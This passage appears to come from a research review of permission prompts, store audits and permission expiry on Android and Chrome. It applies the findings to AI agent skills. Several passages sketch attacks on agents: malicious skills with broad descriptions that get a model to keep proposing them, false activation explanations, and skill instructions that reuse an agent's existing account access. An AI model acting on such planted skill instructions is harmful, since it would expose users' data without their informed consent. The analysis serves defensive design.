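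Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, studied when to show runtime prompts and whether to give a reason, both of which app developers control. They first examined 2,569 requests in popular Android apps. Of these, 70% appeared as soon as the app opened, and only 16% came with an explanation. About half of the explanations stated only that the app needed the permission.

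The team then gave 473 online workers interactive mock-ups of real apps. Each person used four apps, one for each combination of timing and explanation, and said whether they would grant the permission. A typical explanation was "This app requires access to your location to find bus stops nearby."

Asking at the moment of use multiplied the odds of approval by about 1.5, and giving a reason multiplied them by about 2.7. People approved 74% of requests with neither change and 92% with both. Differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in decisions.

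People also felt better informed when they got a reason. Their ratings rose by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale for requests at launch, and by 0.3 for requests in the middle of a task, when the purpose was already clearer. Elbitar's team recommends that developers always give a reason.

That advice makes sense for honest developers, but the team measured how informed people felt, not what they knew about the permission. When asked what the explanation had said, people gave a fully or partly correct answer only 49% of the time. The main effects remained when the team analysed only those who had recalled at least one explanation, so inattentive clicking does not fully explain the effects. And 37% of participants thought the operating system had written the explanation, an error that Shen's team also found among iPhone users.

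The researchers wrote every explanation in the experiment after running each app and checking its code, so all the explanations were reasonable and no false ones were tested. People usually cannot tell a true reason from an invented one by looking at a prompt, so a dishonest developer may gain as much from explaining as an honest one. Explanations would then increase approvals without making people's decisions better informed.

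False explanations are a bigger problem for skills than for apps. On Android, the developer's explanation appears beside a system dialog that names the access in fixed words, so users can at least compare the two. Gemini CLI's activation prompt shows little besides the author's description, so users have almost nothing to check a false reason against.

The layout of a prompt can change people's answers even when it adds no information. *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) reports field experiments with 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site that varied the position of the cookie notice, the number of choices, and which options were highlighted or ticked in advance. Highlighting and pre-ticking had a large effect on what people agreed to. Since these visitors were not knowingly taking part in a laboratory task, the result is a useful check on the experiments with paid workers.

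### Letting the user's own action grant access

All of these designs still prompt users and try to get better decisions from them. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed skipping the prompt when the user's own action already shows that they want to grant access. Someone who presses a camera button wants the app to take a picture, so a separate dialog about the camera adds little.

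An app could draw a fake button or simulate a click on the real one, so in Roesner's design the operating system supplies the button, called an access control gadget. The app chooses where to place the button on the screen but cannot change its appearance, cover it or simulate a click. The system lets the app use the camera for the button's purpose only when a person presses it. A system file picker works similarly, since choosing one photo can give an app that photo without giving it access to the whole album.

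Habituation does less damage here because there is no extra dialog to skip. However, the approach is limited because some access has no matching user action, such as when an app records a running route while the phone is in a pocket. Roesner's team built a prototype and showed that the scheme could work, but a prototype doesn't show how people would fare against malicious software over several weeks.

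In Claude Code, a person can invoke a skill by name, or the model can choose one. Typing the name resembles pressing the camera button, because the person already knows that the skill exists and wants it now. If the agent proposes the skill, the person only reacts. Typing a name to start a skill also differs from the retyping that Bravo-Lillo's team required, where people copied a name to get past a dialog they hadn't opened.

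Having people type a skill's name to run it makes an attack harder. An attacker who hides a malicious skill in a colleague's project can word its description to match many requests, so that the model proposes it repeatedly. But people won't type the name of a skill they have never heard of, so the attacker would have to copy a familiar name or persuade someone to recommend the skill. No experiment covered here has compared typed names with model proposals for skills, so how much this would help is unknown.

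Typing a skill's name doesn't limit what the skill can do. The operating system enforces a fixed meaning for the camera button, whereas a skill's name refers to whatever instructions are in its folder, and those can change while the name stays the same. In Claude Code, typing the name also activates any pre-approvals the author put in the skill's `allowed-tools` line.

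## Field records of install-time and runtime permission decisions

In 2015, Google replaced Android's install-time permission list with runtime prompts, so people could refuse one permission and still use the app. Field records, which log everyday phone and browser use, show that Android users deny about one request in six. It is harder to show that runtime prompts protect people better than the old list did, because nobody has randomly assigned people to one system or the other, and the logs don't identify which requests came from harmful apps.

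### What people had accepted at installation

In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) measured how apps used permissions that people had already accepted. Thirty-six people used loaned phones with a modified version of Android as their main phones for a week. The phones logged each time an app used a permission and whether anything, such as a notification or music playing, showed the person that the app was running.

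The phones logged 27 million permission uses, more than 100,000 per person per day. In 75% of them, the person had no visible sign of the activity, usually because the screen was off. Many were harmless, such as checking for a network connection. But apps also obtained each person's location data roughly 4,600 times a day, 84% of the time without a visible sign. Android displayed an icon when an app used the GPS sensor, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests because apps mostly determined the location in other ways.

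At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from 423 moments when an app had used a sensitive permission, and told them what the app had accessed. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of these uses, most often because they thought the app did not need the data. Thirty of the 36 participants said they would have blocked at least one. They objected to 29% of the uses when they could tell the app was running and 43% when they could not.

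Installing the app had authorised all of these uses, so under the old list people had consented to many that they objected to once they knew about them. They would rarely have found out on their own. The researchers asked participants to pick what the app had accessed from five options before revealing the answer. For the uses they later rejected, participants chose correctly 24% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The 35% is only a stated preference. Rejecting a use had no consequences for participants, and some may have rejected data that the app needed to work.

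Asking about every use would not have solved the problem, because even for the dozen permissions the team considered most sensitive, apps obtained data roughly 5,100 times per person per day, or more than 200 times an hour.

### How people answer runtime prompts

In *Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 people in the United States for six weeks. A research app on the participants' own phones, all with Android 6 or later, recorded each permission decision and often asked for the reason straight afterwards. Participants denied 16% of 2,676 requests, and about half of them denied at least one.

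Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) used a similar method in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement with Android Permissions*, with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions taking part for 30 days each. Participants denied 16.7% of about 36,000 requests.

The two averages are close, but the rates behind them vary a lot. Calendar requests had the lowest denial rate in the American study, at 10%, and the second highest in the international one, at 25%. Average denial rates ranged from 12% in the United States to 33% in Hong Kong, where participants answered few requests. Everyone in both studies had agreed to install a research app that could read parts of their screen, so they may have been less cautious than most people.

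In Bonné's study, participants could give several reasons for denying a runtime request. The most common were that the app shouldn't need the permission (41% of denials), that it would probably work without it (40%), and that they could always grant it later (40%). The last two would have made no sense under the install-time list, when refusing a permission meant giving up the app. Participants said they wanted the screen to go away in only 13% of denials. Cao and colleagues offered the same list of reasons and found much the same pattern.

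Runtime prompts also arrive when people know more about the app. Cao's team surveyed participants after about 30% of the decisions and asked whether they had expected the request. Participants denied 26.9% of unexpected requests and 12.2% of expected ones, and a clear difference remained after the researchers controlled for the permission, the person and the app. Expectations at installation mattered less. Participants denied 14.2% of the requests they had not foreseen when they installed the app and 10.2% of those they had.

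At installation, participants were poor at predicting what an app would ask for. They mostly expected requests that did not come within the 30 days, though some might have come later. For a quarter of the requests that participants answered about both at installation and when the request appeared, they had not expected it at first but did by the time it appeared, evidently because using the app had taught them something about what it needed.

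However, an expected request can still be unsafe. A dishonest developer can add a feature, such as photo sharing in a torch app, to make a permission look natural. People also approved nearly three-quarters of the requests that surprised them.

Participants also denied fewer requests when the app explained them, 7.1% compared with 15.4% without an explanation. This fits the experiment by Elbitar's team, in which giving a reason raised approvals, but here developers chose whether to explain, so their apps may have differed in other ways. The study also did not count refusals on the app's own explanation screen as denials. Elbitar's team did not test false explanations, but real apps do give them. Cao's team cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps in which Liu and colleagues found that many of the stated purposes were wrong.

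People were not always happy with the requests they approved. Participants in Bonné's study were comfortable with 90% of their approvals when asked immediately. At the end of the six weeks, the researchers asked how they would feel about particular apps having particular data, without mentioning that the apps already had access. Participants were not at all comfortable in 29% of cases. These questions also covered apps from before the study and asked about specific data, such as pictures, instead of naming the permission. Some of the discomfort may therefore reflect people learning what they had allowed.

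### What changed with the move to runtime prompts

The apps, the phones and Google's choice of which permissions to ask about all changed along with the prompts, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Nor did anyone record how often people cancelled installations because of the old list. The nearest figure comes from Felt's laboratory group, in which five of 25 people could describe ever having done so. In Bonné's study, about half of the participants denied a permission within six weeks. The samples and methods differ, but refusing has probably become more common because it costs less. (The 17% of people who looked at the old list and the 16% of requests denied at runtime are similar only by coincidence, since one counts people who paid attention and the other counts refusals.)

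Records from Android suggest that runtime prompts interrupted people no more often than install-time lists would have, even though an app can ask several times at runtime. A list would have appeared before every installation. Participants in Bonné's study each installed about 20 apps and answered about 17 permission requests. Cao's participants installed twice as many apps as the number of requests they answered.

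The drawback on Android has more to do with timing. A runtime prompt appears in the middle of a task, and refusing may stop the person from finishing it. The prompt also comes too late to help them choose between apps. In Bonné's study, permissions influenced only 5% of installations, and in under 2% the person said they had picked an app because it asked for fewer permissions than others. Losing the chance to compare permissions before installing may matter little, since few people read the old install-time list.

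To judge permission prompts as a safeguard, researchers would need to know the catch rate, which is the share of harmful requests that people refuse. Neither Bonné's team nor Cao's assessed whether the apps were harmful, so the catch rate can't be calculated from their figures. A higher overall denial rate would not by itself mean better protection, because people may also refuse reasonable requests. For example, a user who denies location access to a navigation app may get lost, and the same user may still approve a game's request for contacts that exposes friends' details to an advertiser.

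### Ask on first use

Android can't ask about every use of a permission, so it asks the first time an app uses one and applies the answer to that app's later uses. For example, someone might give a shopping app their location to find the nearest branch. A week later, the app can read their location to choose advertisements without asking again.

Wijesekera and colleagues estimated how well such answers carry over by looking at cases where a participant judged the same app and permission twice in the end-of-week survey. The second answer matched the first 51.3% of the time, close to chance. Among cases where the app was visible both times or hidden both times, the answers matched 83.5% of the time. The researchers proposed that phones prompt users once for each combination of app, permission and visibility, which would have meant about 34 prompts per person in the first week.

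*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger test of the same idea, with 131 people who took part for about a month on average. Up to once a day, participants saw a prompt about something an app had just done and said whether they would have allowed it. They wanted to deny 60% of the 4,224 uses they were asked about.

The team then simulated different permission systems. For ask-on-first-use, they compared each person's first answer about an app and a permission with that person's later answers about the same pair, and counted the matches. The median accuracy was 84.6%. The install-time system, which allows every use once the app is installed, scored 25%.

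The 25% figure measures what the old system permitted. It can't show how well people judged the permission list, because the simulation covers only apps that people had installed and leaves out cases where someone read the list and cancelled. Still, the comparison strongly suggests that a person's answer about one use predicts their later wishes better than their decision to install the app does.

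Ask on first use was right 84.6% of the time in the larger study, compared with 51.3% in the study two years earlier. One reason is that 53% of the larger study's participants allowed or denied at least 90% of requests regardless of the circumstances, so repeating their first answer was almost always right. For the other 47%, ask on first use was right only 64.5% of the time. Taking the app's visibility into account did not help this group (64.3%), although it had greatly improved accuracy in the earlier study.

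Both figures may also make ask on first use look better than it is, because the simulations considered only uses that exposed data. In practice, Android's prompt can appear when an app only checks whether the phone has a location sensor. The user's answer to that harmless request then applies every time the app reads the location, including the first.

These participants wanted to deny 60% of uses, far more than the 16% of requests that people denied in the studies by Bonné's and Cao's teams. More than half of Wijesekera's questions concerned scans of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a person's location but may seem to serve no purpose. The prompt also made clear that denying would not block anything, so people could object without losing a feature. In practice, people would therefore probably refuse less than 60% of uses. They may still object to more than the 16% of requests they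 deny, because real prompts appear only once for each permission, often when the person wants the feature.

The same problem is worse when a user approves a skill only once, at installation. A phone reuses the user's answer about one kind of access, but an agent could reuse approval of a whole set of instructions in a project with different files and passwords.

### Predicting the answer

Wijesekera and colleagues tried to reduce these mismatches without asking more often. They built a classifier, a program that learns from past answers to predict the next one. Its inputs were the permission, the time of day, whether the app was visible, and how often the person had denied similar requests, including those made while the same other app was on the screen. They trained it on other people's answers and then on as many as 12 answers from the person whose choices it had to predict.

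With 12 answers, the classifier matched people's choices 96.8% of the time. The error rate fell to 3.2%, from 15.4% under ask-on-first-use. The paper calls this a fourfold reduction, but it is closer to fivefold.

An error in this study is a decision by the system that differed from the person's own answer. Some errors would expose data by allowing a use the person wanted to deny, and others could break a feature by denying a use the person wanted to allow. The researchers did not check whether the person's answer was wise. If someone would have let a malicious app read their messages, a classifier that allowed it would count as correct. Anyone who trains a similar system on people's approvals of agent actions will face the same problem.

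People who are easy to predict also raise the average considerably. Among the 47% whose answers varied, the classifier made 43% fewer errors than ask-on-first-use, for an accuracy of about 80%. The team also assumed that no app would try to fool the classifier. An app could do so by delaying its request until the person opened another app that they usually had open when approving requests.

### Permission prompts in Chrome

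Browser makers can record users' responses on a far larger scale than researchers who lend out phones. Akhawe and Felt used this scale in 2013 to study how often people click through security warnings. But a browser shows a security warning when it has some evidence of danger, while it shows a permission prompt whenever a website requests access.

Websites often ask for permission, most commonly to send notifications, which are short messages that appear even when the site is closed. *“Shhh...be quiet!” Reducing the Unwanted Interruptions of Notification Permission Prompts on Chrome* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 800 million responses to these prompts in March 2020. People allowed 10% of them on desktop and 21% on Android phones.

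The other responses depended heavily on the prompt's design. On desktop computers, where people can keep browsing without answering, the average user denied 15% of prompts, closed 37% without answering and ignored 36%. On Android, where the prompt blocked the page until the user responded, the average user denied 54% and ignored only 3%. Websites and browsing habits differ between the two, but many of the Android denials were probably just the quickest way back to the page, which is another reason not to treat a denial as a considered judgement.

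The permission a site requests matters even more. Harbach (2024), in *Websites Need Your Permission Too*, analysed 28 days of records from more than 100 million desktop Chrome installations and separated prompts that appeared within five seconds of a click or keypress on the site from all others.

| Permission | Recent click or keypress | Allowed | Denied | Closed | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
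| Notifications | No | 10.4% | 10.2% | 36.6% | 42.9% |
| Notifications | Yes | 19.9% | 12.7% | 37.5% | 29.9% |
| Location | No | 9.0% | 6.3% | 30.9% | 53.8% |
| Location | Yes | 27.4% | 9.8% | 34.5% | 28.3% |
| Microphone | No | 60.9% | 5.1% | 24.8% | 9.2% |
| Microphone | Yes | 65.1% | 6.2% | 24.8% | 3.9% |
| Camera | No | 66.8% | 5.6% | 18.5% | 9.2% |
| Camera | Yes | 70.3% | 5.9% | 20.9% | 2.8% |

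People allowed most requests for the microphone and camera, perhaps because sites often ask for them when someone is joining a call. They allowed location requests three times as often after a recent click or keypress, but 84% of the prompts for these four permissions appeared without a recent click or keypress. Websites can ask for permission as soon as the page loads, and no store reviews the sites first.

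Harbach also surveyed 25,706 Chrome users just after they had responded to a prompt. A recent click or keypress made little difference to how easy they found the decision, how sure they were of the site's reason for asking, or whether they gave a rational reason for their choice. Asking just after a click or keypress is therefore associated with more approvals, but there is little sign that people understand more when they approve. Timing prompts this way would also suit agents badly, because people expect an agent to keep working while they do something else.

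### Quieting the prompts people refuse

Google wanted to keep notification prompts because some people accept them, so Bilogrevic and colleagues designed a quieter version. Chrome blocks the request and shows a small crossed-out bell, or a narrow bar on phones. People can click either one if they want the notifications.

Chrome used two rules to decide when to show the quiet version. Under the first, Chrome quieted a site's requests if the site was among the 5% that people denied most often and people denied more than 49% of its requests, counting only clear yes or no answers. Under the second, anyone who denied three notification requests in a row within 28 days got quiet prompts from then on. People could also turn on quiet prompts themselves.

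The rule for websites gave their owners a reason to behave better, because a listed site could get off the list. Chrome still showed the ordinary prompt to 30% of a listed site's visitors, so it could detect when people had started to accept the site's requests and then remove the site from the list.

The team tested these rules on more than 40 million users, randomly assigning each to get quiet prompts when a rule applied or to see only ordinary prompts. The table shows the average response per user over ten days.

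| Response | Desktop, ordinary only | Desktop, with quieting | Android, ordinary only | Android, with quieting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 10% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Denied | 14.5% | 11.5% | 56.1% | 38.5% |
| Ignored | 39.6% | 44.4% | 4% | 20% |

Because assignment was random, these differences can be attributed to quieting. Many people who would have had to deny a request could now ignore it, and approvals hardly fell.

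Approvals held up because Chrome used quiet prompts for only some notification requests. In an earlier test, Chrome's trial version used them for every request. With the designs Google later adopted, approvals fell by 79% on desktop and 89% on Android. Users of a trial version may not be typical, but the size of the drop suggests many people who would accept an ordinary prompt won't go looking for a quiet one.

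Websites on the list accounted for only 1% to 3% of notification requests, and the rule about three denials applied to only 14% of desktop users. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google replaced the second rule with a model that runs on the user's computer. The model uses the user's responses to prompts over the past 28 days, what the site is asking for and whether the user has just clicked or typed something. Chrome uses the model only for people who have seen at least four ordinary prompts in that time. It still applies the list of websites, with an even less noticeable prompt.

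In records from June 2023, Chrome consulted the model for 43% of desktop notification requests and quieted 96% of those. It consulted the model for 24% of location requests and quieted 81% of those. People allowed only about 1% of the quieted requests, which the team counted as 99% precision.

That precision is hard to interpret, because a prompt designed to escape notice will get few approvals whether or not people want what the site offers. In the team's own survey of people who had just had a request quieted, about half of the 13,109 responses came from people who had not noticed the prompt. When asked how likely they were to grant the site access after all, 25% said very or extremely likely. Only 40% picked a first step that would have helped them do so.

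Harbach and colleagues suggest that people often say one thing about privacy and do another, but some of the gap between 25% and 1% could also come from people who wanted to allow the request and didn't know how. The 25% is also uncertain because few of those invited took the survey. About 84% of respondents found the feature at least moderately helpful, and 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it.

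Quieting works well for notifications partly because a wrong refusal does little harm. Someone who misses a shop's announcements can turn them on later. If an agent quietly declined to load a skill, the person might get a worse result without knowing why, and if it quietly loaded one it shouldn't have, the mistake could be impossible to undo.

### Revoking permissions and letting them expire

People can correct a careless approval by withdrawing it, but they rarely do. Only 8% of the permission decisions recorded by Cao and colleagues were made in Android's settings, and most of those granted a permission rather than withdrawing one.

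Prange, Knierim and colleagues (2024), in *I do (not) need that Feature!*, studied these later changes more closely. They used a phone app to check the permission settings of 132 people, mostly young Europeans, every two hours for two weeks, and to question them about any change. People often revoked several permissions in a short time, as if tidying up. They mostly revoked permissions from apps they rarely used, or permissions that an app did not need for its main purpose. They kept the sensitive permissions that their regular apps depended on.

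Lack of awareness is part of the difficulty. Prange and colleagues cite a survey by Frik and colleagues in which many people did not know about their phones' permission settings. Reminders might work best when someone has already begun to revoke permissions, since people seem willing to deal with several at once. However, the two-week record may overstate how active people are, because newer versions of Android also withdraw permissions automatically, and the app could not always distinguish those changes from the user's own.

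Since version 11, released in 2020, Android has removed permissions from apps that people have stopped using. It also lets people allow location, microphone or camera access once, after which the app has to ask again. In Cao's study, which ended shortly before that release, participants would have preferred a temporary permission for 24% of the requests they approved. Android 10 already let people limit location access to times when they were using the app, and participants with that version chose this limit for two-thirds of the location requests they approved.

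These options fix some of the problems with ask-on-first-use. A permission that works only while the app is open prevents the hidden uses that Wijesekera's participants objected to most. A one-time permission doesn't carry over to later occasions, so the user has to answer another prompt.

Chrome has also automatically removed unused permissions from websites since 2023, according to Android Authority. In October 2025, Android Authority's *Chrome's got a new trick to spare you from useless notifications* reported that Chrome would start withdrawing notification permission from sites that people rarely interact with, as it already did for camera and location permissions. Users can restore a permission or turn the feature off. Tech Newsday's *Google’s latest Chrome update blocks unwanted website notifications for users* (2025) reported that Chrome extended this feature from Android to desktop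 computers that December, and cited Google's finding that people interact with fewer than 1% of notifications.

Harbach notes that Apple's Safari browser remembers a location decision for at most one day, after which the site can ask again. This limits how long a bad approval lasts, but even sites that people trust and visit daily have to keep asking, which could lead to the kind of habituation that Vance's team measured.

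Expiry based on disuse avoids that drawback because it affects only software that people have stopped using. It would remove an agent skill that someone tried once and forgot. An agent can choose skills by itself, though, so the rule would have to count only the times a person asked for a skill. Otherwise, a malicious skill with a broad description could keep its approval from expiring by matching many tasks. The rule also doesn't help when an author changes the instructions of a skill that someone relies on every day.

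## Audits of app and extension stores

People who install from an official store answer permission prompts only for software the store has already accepted. The 20 Android users Kelley's team interviewed in 2011 all believed, or hoped, that somebody checked apps first. Store review does this and spares users from having to judge the software it rejects, but any harmful software it misses looks like everything else in the store.

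Researchers audit a store by examining its software, so their results don't depend on what people remember or say about themselves. A store's own staff can see every submission, including those they reject, but they are reporting on their own work. Outside researchers are more independent, though they mostly see software the store has accepted.

### How stores check software

Automated review often starts with a scanner that reads an app's files without running them and looks for code already known to be harmful, or for functions that don't fit the app's purpose. This takes so little computing that it can be done for every submission. But Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues (2014) point out in *Hulk* that such an analysis is incomplete for browser extensions that load part of their code from a server.

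A store can also run the software in a test environment, such as a simulated phone, and record what it does. This misses any behaviour that doesn't occur during the test. Human reviewers can judge questions that are hard to automate, such as whether a torch app has a good reason to read contacts. They are slow, so stores use automated checks to decide where reviewers should look.

Stores consider the publisher as well as the software, and may ban an account that has published malware. They can repeat any of these checks after listing an app and remove it if they find a problem. They can also allow only certain kinds of app to request a sensitive permission. Reviewers can then reject any other app that requests it without having to prove abuse.

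Bouncer, Google's early automated scanner for Android, combined several of these methods. Lockheimer (2012), in *Android and Security*, announced it as a way to scan the Android Market without making developers go through approval. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'Bouncer' tasked with taking on Android malware*, Google ran every app on a simulated Android phone and compared its behaviour with that of earlier apps. Google also analysed new developer accounts to keep out repeat offenders.

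Lockheimer credited Bouncer with a 40% fall in potentially malicious downloads. MIT Technology Review (2012) reported that the fall was between the first and second halves of 2011, but described it as a fall in malicious apps, not downloads. This is weak evidence of Bouncer's effect, because Google could count only what it recognised as malicious and had no similar market without a scanner for comparison. The dates do suggest that the people Kelley's team interviewed in the summer of 2011 were less mistaken than they seemed about whether anyone checked apps. The researchers thought nobody did, but Google had quietly started scanning apps around that time.

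### Three years of enforcement in the Chrome Web Store

*Trends and Lessons from Three Years Fighting Malicious Extensions* (Jagpal, Dingle and colleagues, 2015) describes how Google screened Chrome extensions with a system called WebEval. The system analysed each extension's code, ran the extension in a test browser that imitated a person using the web, and checked the developer's record. A classifier combined the results. Human experts also identified threats and corrected the classifier's mistakes.

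Over three years, Google detected 9,523 malicious extensions, nearly 10% of all those submitted to the Chrome Web Store. It removed half of them within 25 minutes of their creation, before many people could have installed them. Google reported that its detection system, WebEval, caught 96.5% of malicious extensions. Human experts contributed to the verdicts, so a store that relies on software alone might catch fewer.

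Fewer than 100 malicious extensions, about 1% of those Google found, escaped immediate detection, but they infected more than 50 million Chrome users. They averaged more than half a million users each. A store can therefore catch almost every malicious extension and still leave many people exposed if the few it misses are popular.

The 96.5% also can't include extensions that nobody ever recognised as malicious. Google could count a miss only if someone discovered it later.

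### What stayed in the store

Kapravelos and colleagues examined the same store from outside, collecting 47,940 of its extensions. They ran these, and 392 more that other Windows programs had installed, in a monitored browser. Many extensions act only on pages with particular contents, so the team built test pages that supply whatever an extension looks for. For example, if an extension searches for a frame that might hold an advertisement, the page creates one and records what the extension does next. The team also simulated visits to a million popular websites to trigger extensions that react to certain addresses.

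Hulk, an analysis system, labelled 130 of the 48,332 extensions malicious and 4,712 suspicious. The malicious label required clearly harmful behaviour, such as preventing users from uninstalling the extension (56 extensions) or taking passwords from forms (39). Most of the suspicious extensions either added outside code to web pages, which legitimate extensions also do, or requested files that no longer existed, which left the analysis incomplete.

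About 0.3% of the extensions Hulk tested were malicious, far below the nearly 10% that Jagpal's team found among submissions. Google's screening probably explains part of the gap, since most of the extensions Hulk tested had already passed it. But Hulk also defined malicious narrowly, and its tests could not trigger every kind of behaviour. One extension that added outside code to every page the user visited was installed in 5.6 million browsers.

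In *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024) measured how long harmful extensions stay listed. They used ChromeStats, a service that has copied the store's listings daily since July 2020, and identified 10,426 extensions that Google had removed for malware by May 2023. On average, Google removed them 380 days after their last update. One of them, TeleApp, was last updated in December 2013 and stayed in the store until June 2022.

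Google could have removed most malware almost at once and still taken a year to find the rest, which would explain both the 25 minutes in the Google study and the 380-day delay. The two studies cover different years and different extensions. A service that visits the store once a day will rarely record an extension that Google deletes within half an hour, so Hsu's figures mostly describe malware that got past the first checks.

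Hsu's team considers the 380 days a lower bound, because an extension may have been harmful before its last update. But the figure could be too high for some older extensions, which could load new code from a server without an update and so might have turned harmful long after their last one.

The malware extensions had a combined 280 million users when Google removed them. That total counts a person once for each malware extension they had, so fewer individuals were affected. Most harmful extensions had very few users, but a quarter of the malware extensions had more than 5,000. A quarter of the extensions not known to be harmful had at least 220 users.

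Hsu and colleagues also followed 184 extensions with exploitable security flaws. These extensions had 2.9 million users. About half were still in the store with the same flaw two years after researchers disclosed it. Their developers seem to have been well-meaning, so a review that checks only for malicious intent would pass them.

*It’s not Easy* (2025) notes that every new extension has to pass Google's vetting before release. When vetting misses a malicious extension, Google sometimes depends on outsiders to find it. Sophos' *Google pulls 500 malicious Chrome extensions after researcher tip-off* describes extensions that were already on millions of users' computers when researchers reported them for stealing browsing data and committing advertising fraud.

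### Whether permissions, ratings or publishers give harmful extensions away

A permission prompt would be most useful if harmful software requested noticeably more permissions than harmless software. Kapravelos and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference between the two. Hsu's team found that malware extensions requested a median of four browser features, compared with one for extensions not known to be harmful, but both groups mostly requested the same features.

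Among extensions not known to be harmful, the most common site permission was access to every website, which triggers Chrome's warning "Read and change all your data on all websites". That permission was not in the top ten among malware extensions, although a set of 1,130 extensions with similar lists of sites skews the malware ranking. Even so, the results provide no evidence that Chrome's broadest common warning identifies malware.

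A person who fully understood that warning would therefore know how much damage an extension could do, but not whether it was likely to do any.

User ratings did not help identify malware either. Felt's team had suggested that attentive users might protect others by writing bad reviews. Among rated extensions, Hsu and colleagues found a median rating of 4.997 out of 5 for malware and 5 for extensions not known to be harmful. About half of the malware extensions had no ratings. Fake reviews may have raised some scores.

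The publisher's record was more useful. Developers who had published at least one malware extension had published 4.9 of them on average, and 30 developers had more than 100 each. Google had removed 1,041 malware extensions from a single developer, who still had 434 other extensions in the store in May 2023. A bad record is a good reason to look more closely at a developer's next extension, but it doesn't prove that the extension is harmful, since these developers had also published an average of 3.6 extensions not known to be harmful. Nor can it help catch a developer's first malware extension.

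Google could probably also have made better use of copied code to find suspect extensions. Hsu's team found nine screenshot extensions that shared an identical background script. Google removed three of them for breaking its rules, each on a different date between January and March 2023, although none had changed in that time. The researchers concluded that Google was not comparing extensions' code during review. If it had been, the first removal could have led reviewers to the other eight.

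Matching code does not prove that an extension is harmful. Hsu's team found 321 groups of matching extensions in which every extension was malicious, rule-breaking or flawed, but another 653 groups mixed such extensions with ones that had no known problem. One extension with no known problem shared its code with a malicious extension but lacked the permissions that the harmful part needed. In this case the manifest limited the damage, even though permissions are a poor way to recognise malware.

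### Google Play compared with other sources of apps

*How Did That Get In My Phone?* (Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge, 2020) compared the official Android store with other sources of apps, using records from 12 million devices running a security company's software between June and September 2019. The researchers counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus products flagged it, which includes both malware and nuisances such as aggressive advertising. Over the four months, 18.3% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app.

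| Source of the app | Share of all installations | Share of unwanted installations | Share of the source's app files that were unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and transfers from an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Android's package installer, mostly used by hand | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Software from phone makers and carriers | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
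| Web browsers | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 3.8% |

Google Play had a lower share of unwanted files than any other large source, but it supplied two-thirds of unwanted installations because people get most of their apps there. The share varied widely among other stores. It was 0.7% in Amazon's store and 11.7% in Huawei's.

Kotzias and colleagues describe other stores as about five times as risky as Google Play. That ratio is based on app files, with each file counted once however many people installed it. The shares of installations in the table imply that an installation from another store was about 2.4 times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. This second ratio is a better guide to the risk a user takes with each installation.

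The researchers plausibly attribute Google Play's lower rate to its defences, but the stores may also have received different submissions, since developers choose where to publish and users choose where to get their apps. The team had antivirus results for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as harmless, so the true rates were probably higher.

Successful screening could make permission prompts harder to use well. Only about 0.6% of Google Play files are unwanted, so almost every request a person sees comes from acceptable software. The students in the experiment by Vance's team became less likely to refuse risky apps even though they saw such apps often. People who see harmful requests far less often might do worse, although no study covered here has tested this.

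### Restricting who may ask

Many of the people Felt's team met in the coffee shop could not tell whether their own apps could send text messages. In October 2018, Google reduced users' need to know this by limiting which apps could request access to text messages and call logs. According to Inverse's *Google has cut app requests on Android for call and text data*, only the user's chosen default app for messages or calls could have this data. The following January, Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, told developers that Google would remove apps requesting these permissions unless they had submitted a declaration form.

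Google (2020) later reported that the number of apps with access to this data had fallen by 98%, and that the remaining 2% needed it for their main function. The before-and-after figure has no comparison group, but Google removed apps that did not comply, so there is little doubt that the rule was the main cause of the drop. The rule worked without requiring users to notice or understand anything.

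The figure measures access, not how many of the apps had misused people's messages or how many legitimate ones lost a useful feature.

Android can now block the installation of apps from outside Google's store without leaving the decision to the user. It can do this when someone tries to install an app from a web browser or messaging app and the app requests certain sensitive permissions. Google counted 266 million blocked attempts in 2025, involving 872,000 different apps, or roughly 300 attempts per app. These figures do not measure how many of the apps were harmful, because Android blocks apps for requesting the permissions, before they can abuse them.

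These rules work only if the store has a permission to withhold. If a skill tells an agent to read messages through an account the agent can already use, the skill requests no new permission that a marketplace could refuse. The marketplace would have to find the instruction in the skill's text, or the platform would first have to give skills enforceable permissions.

Google also tried to persuade developers to request fewer permissions. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019) describes a notice that Google began showing developers in August 2017, when they submitted an app for testing. For each app, an algorithm picked 150 to 200 similar apps, based on their descriptions and on which apps people tended to look at together. Developers got a notice if their app requested a permission that fewer than 1% of the similar apps used. Google raised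 the threshold to 3% in September 2018.

The notice said that unnecessary permissions could affect an app's visibility in the store, but developers could decide whether to remove them. By February 2019, notices had gone out for 19,215 apps, and developers had removed at least one permission from 59% of them.

Much of that would probably have happened anyway. Peddinti's team also looked at 12,000 apps that had equally unusual permissions but whose developers did not receive the testing report, and developers removed a permission from 45% of those too. The gap of 14 percentage points is a better estimate of the notice's effect. It is still rough because Google did not assign developers to the two groups at random, and developers who use a testing report may take more care in general. Among more than a million apps with no unusual requests, developers removed a permission from 9%.

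Developers removed only 20% of the permissions that the notices mentioned. They gave up access to the phone's list of accounts in 65% of cases but access to the camera in only 7%. They also removed eight times as many permissions that the notices had not mentioned, which suggests that the notices led some developers to review everything their app requested.

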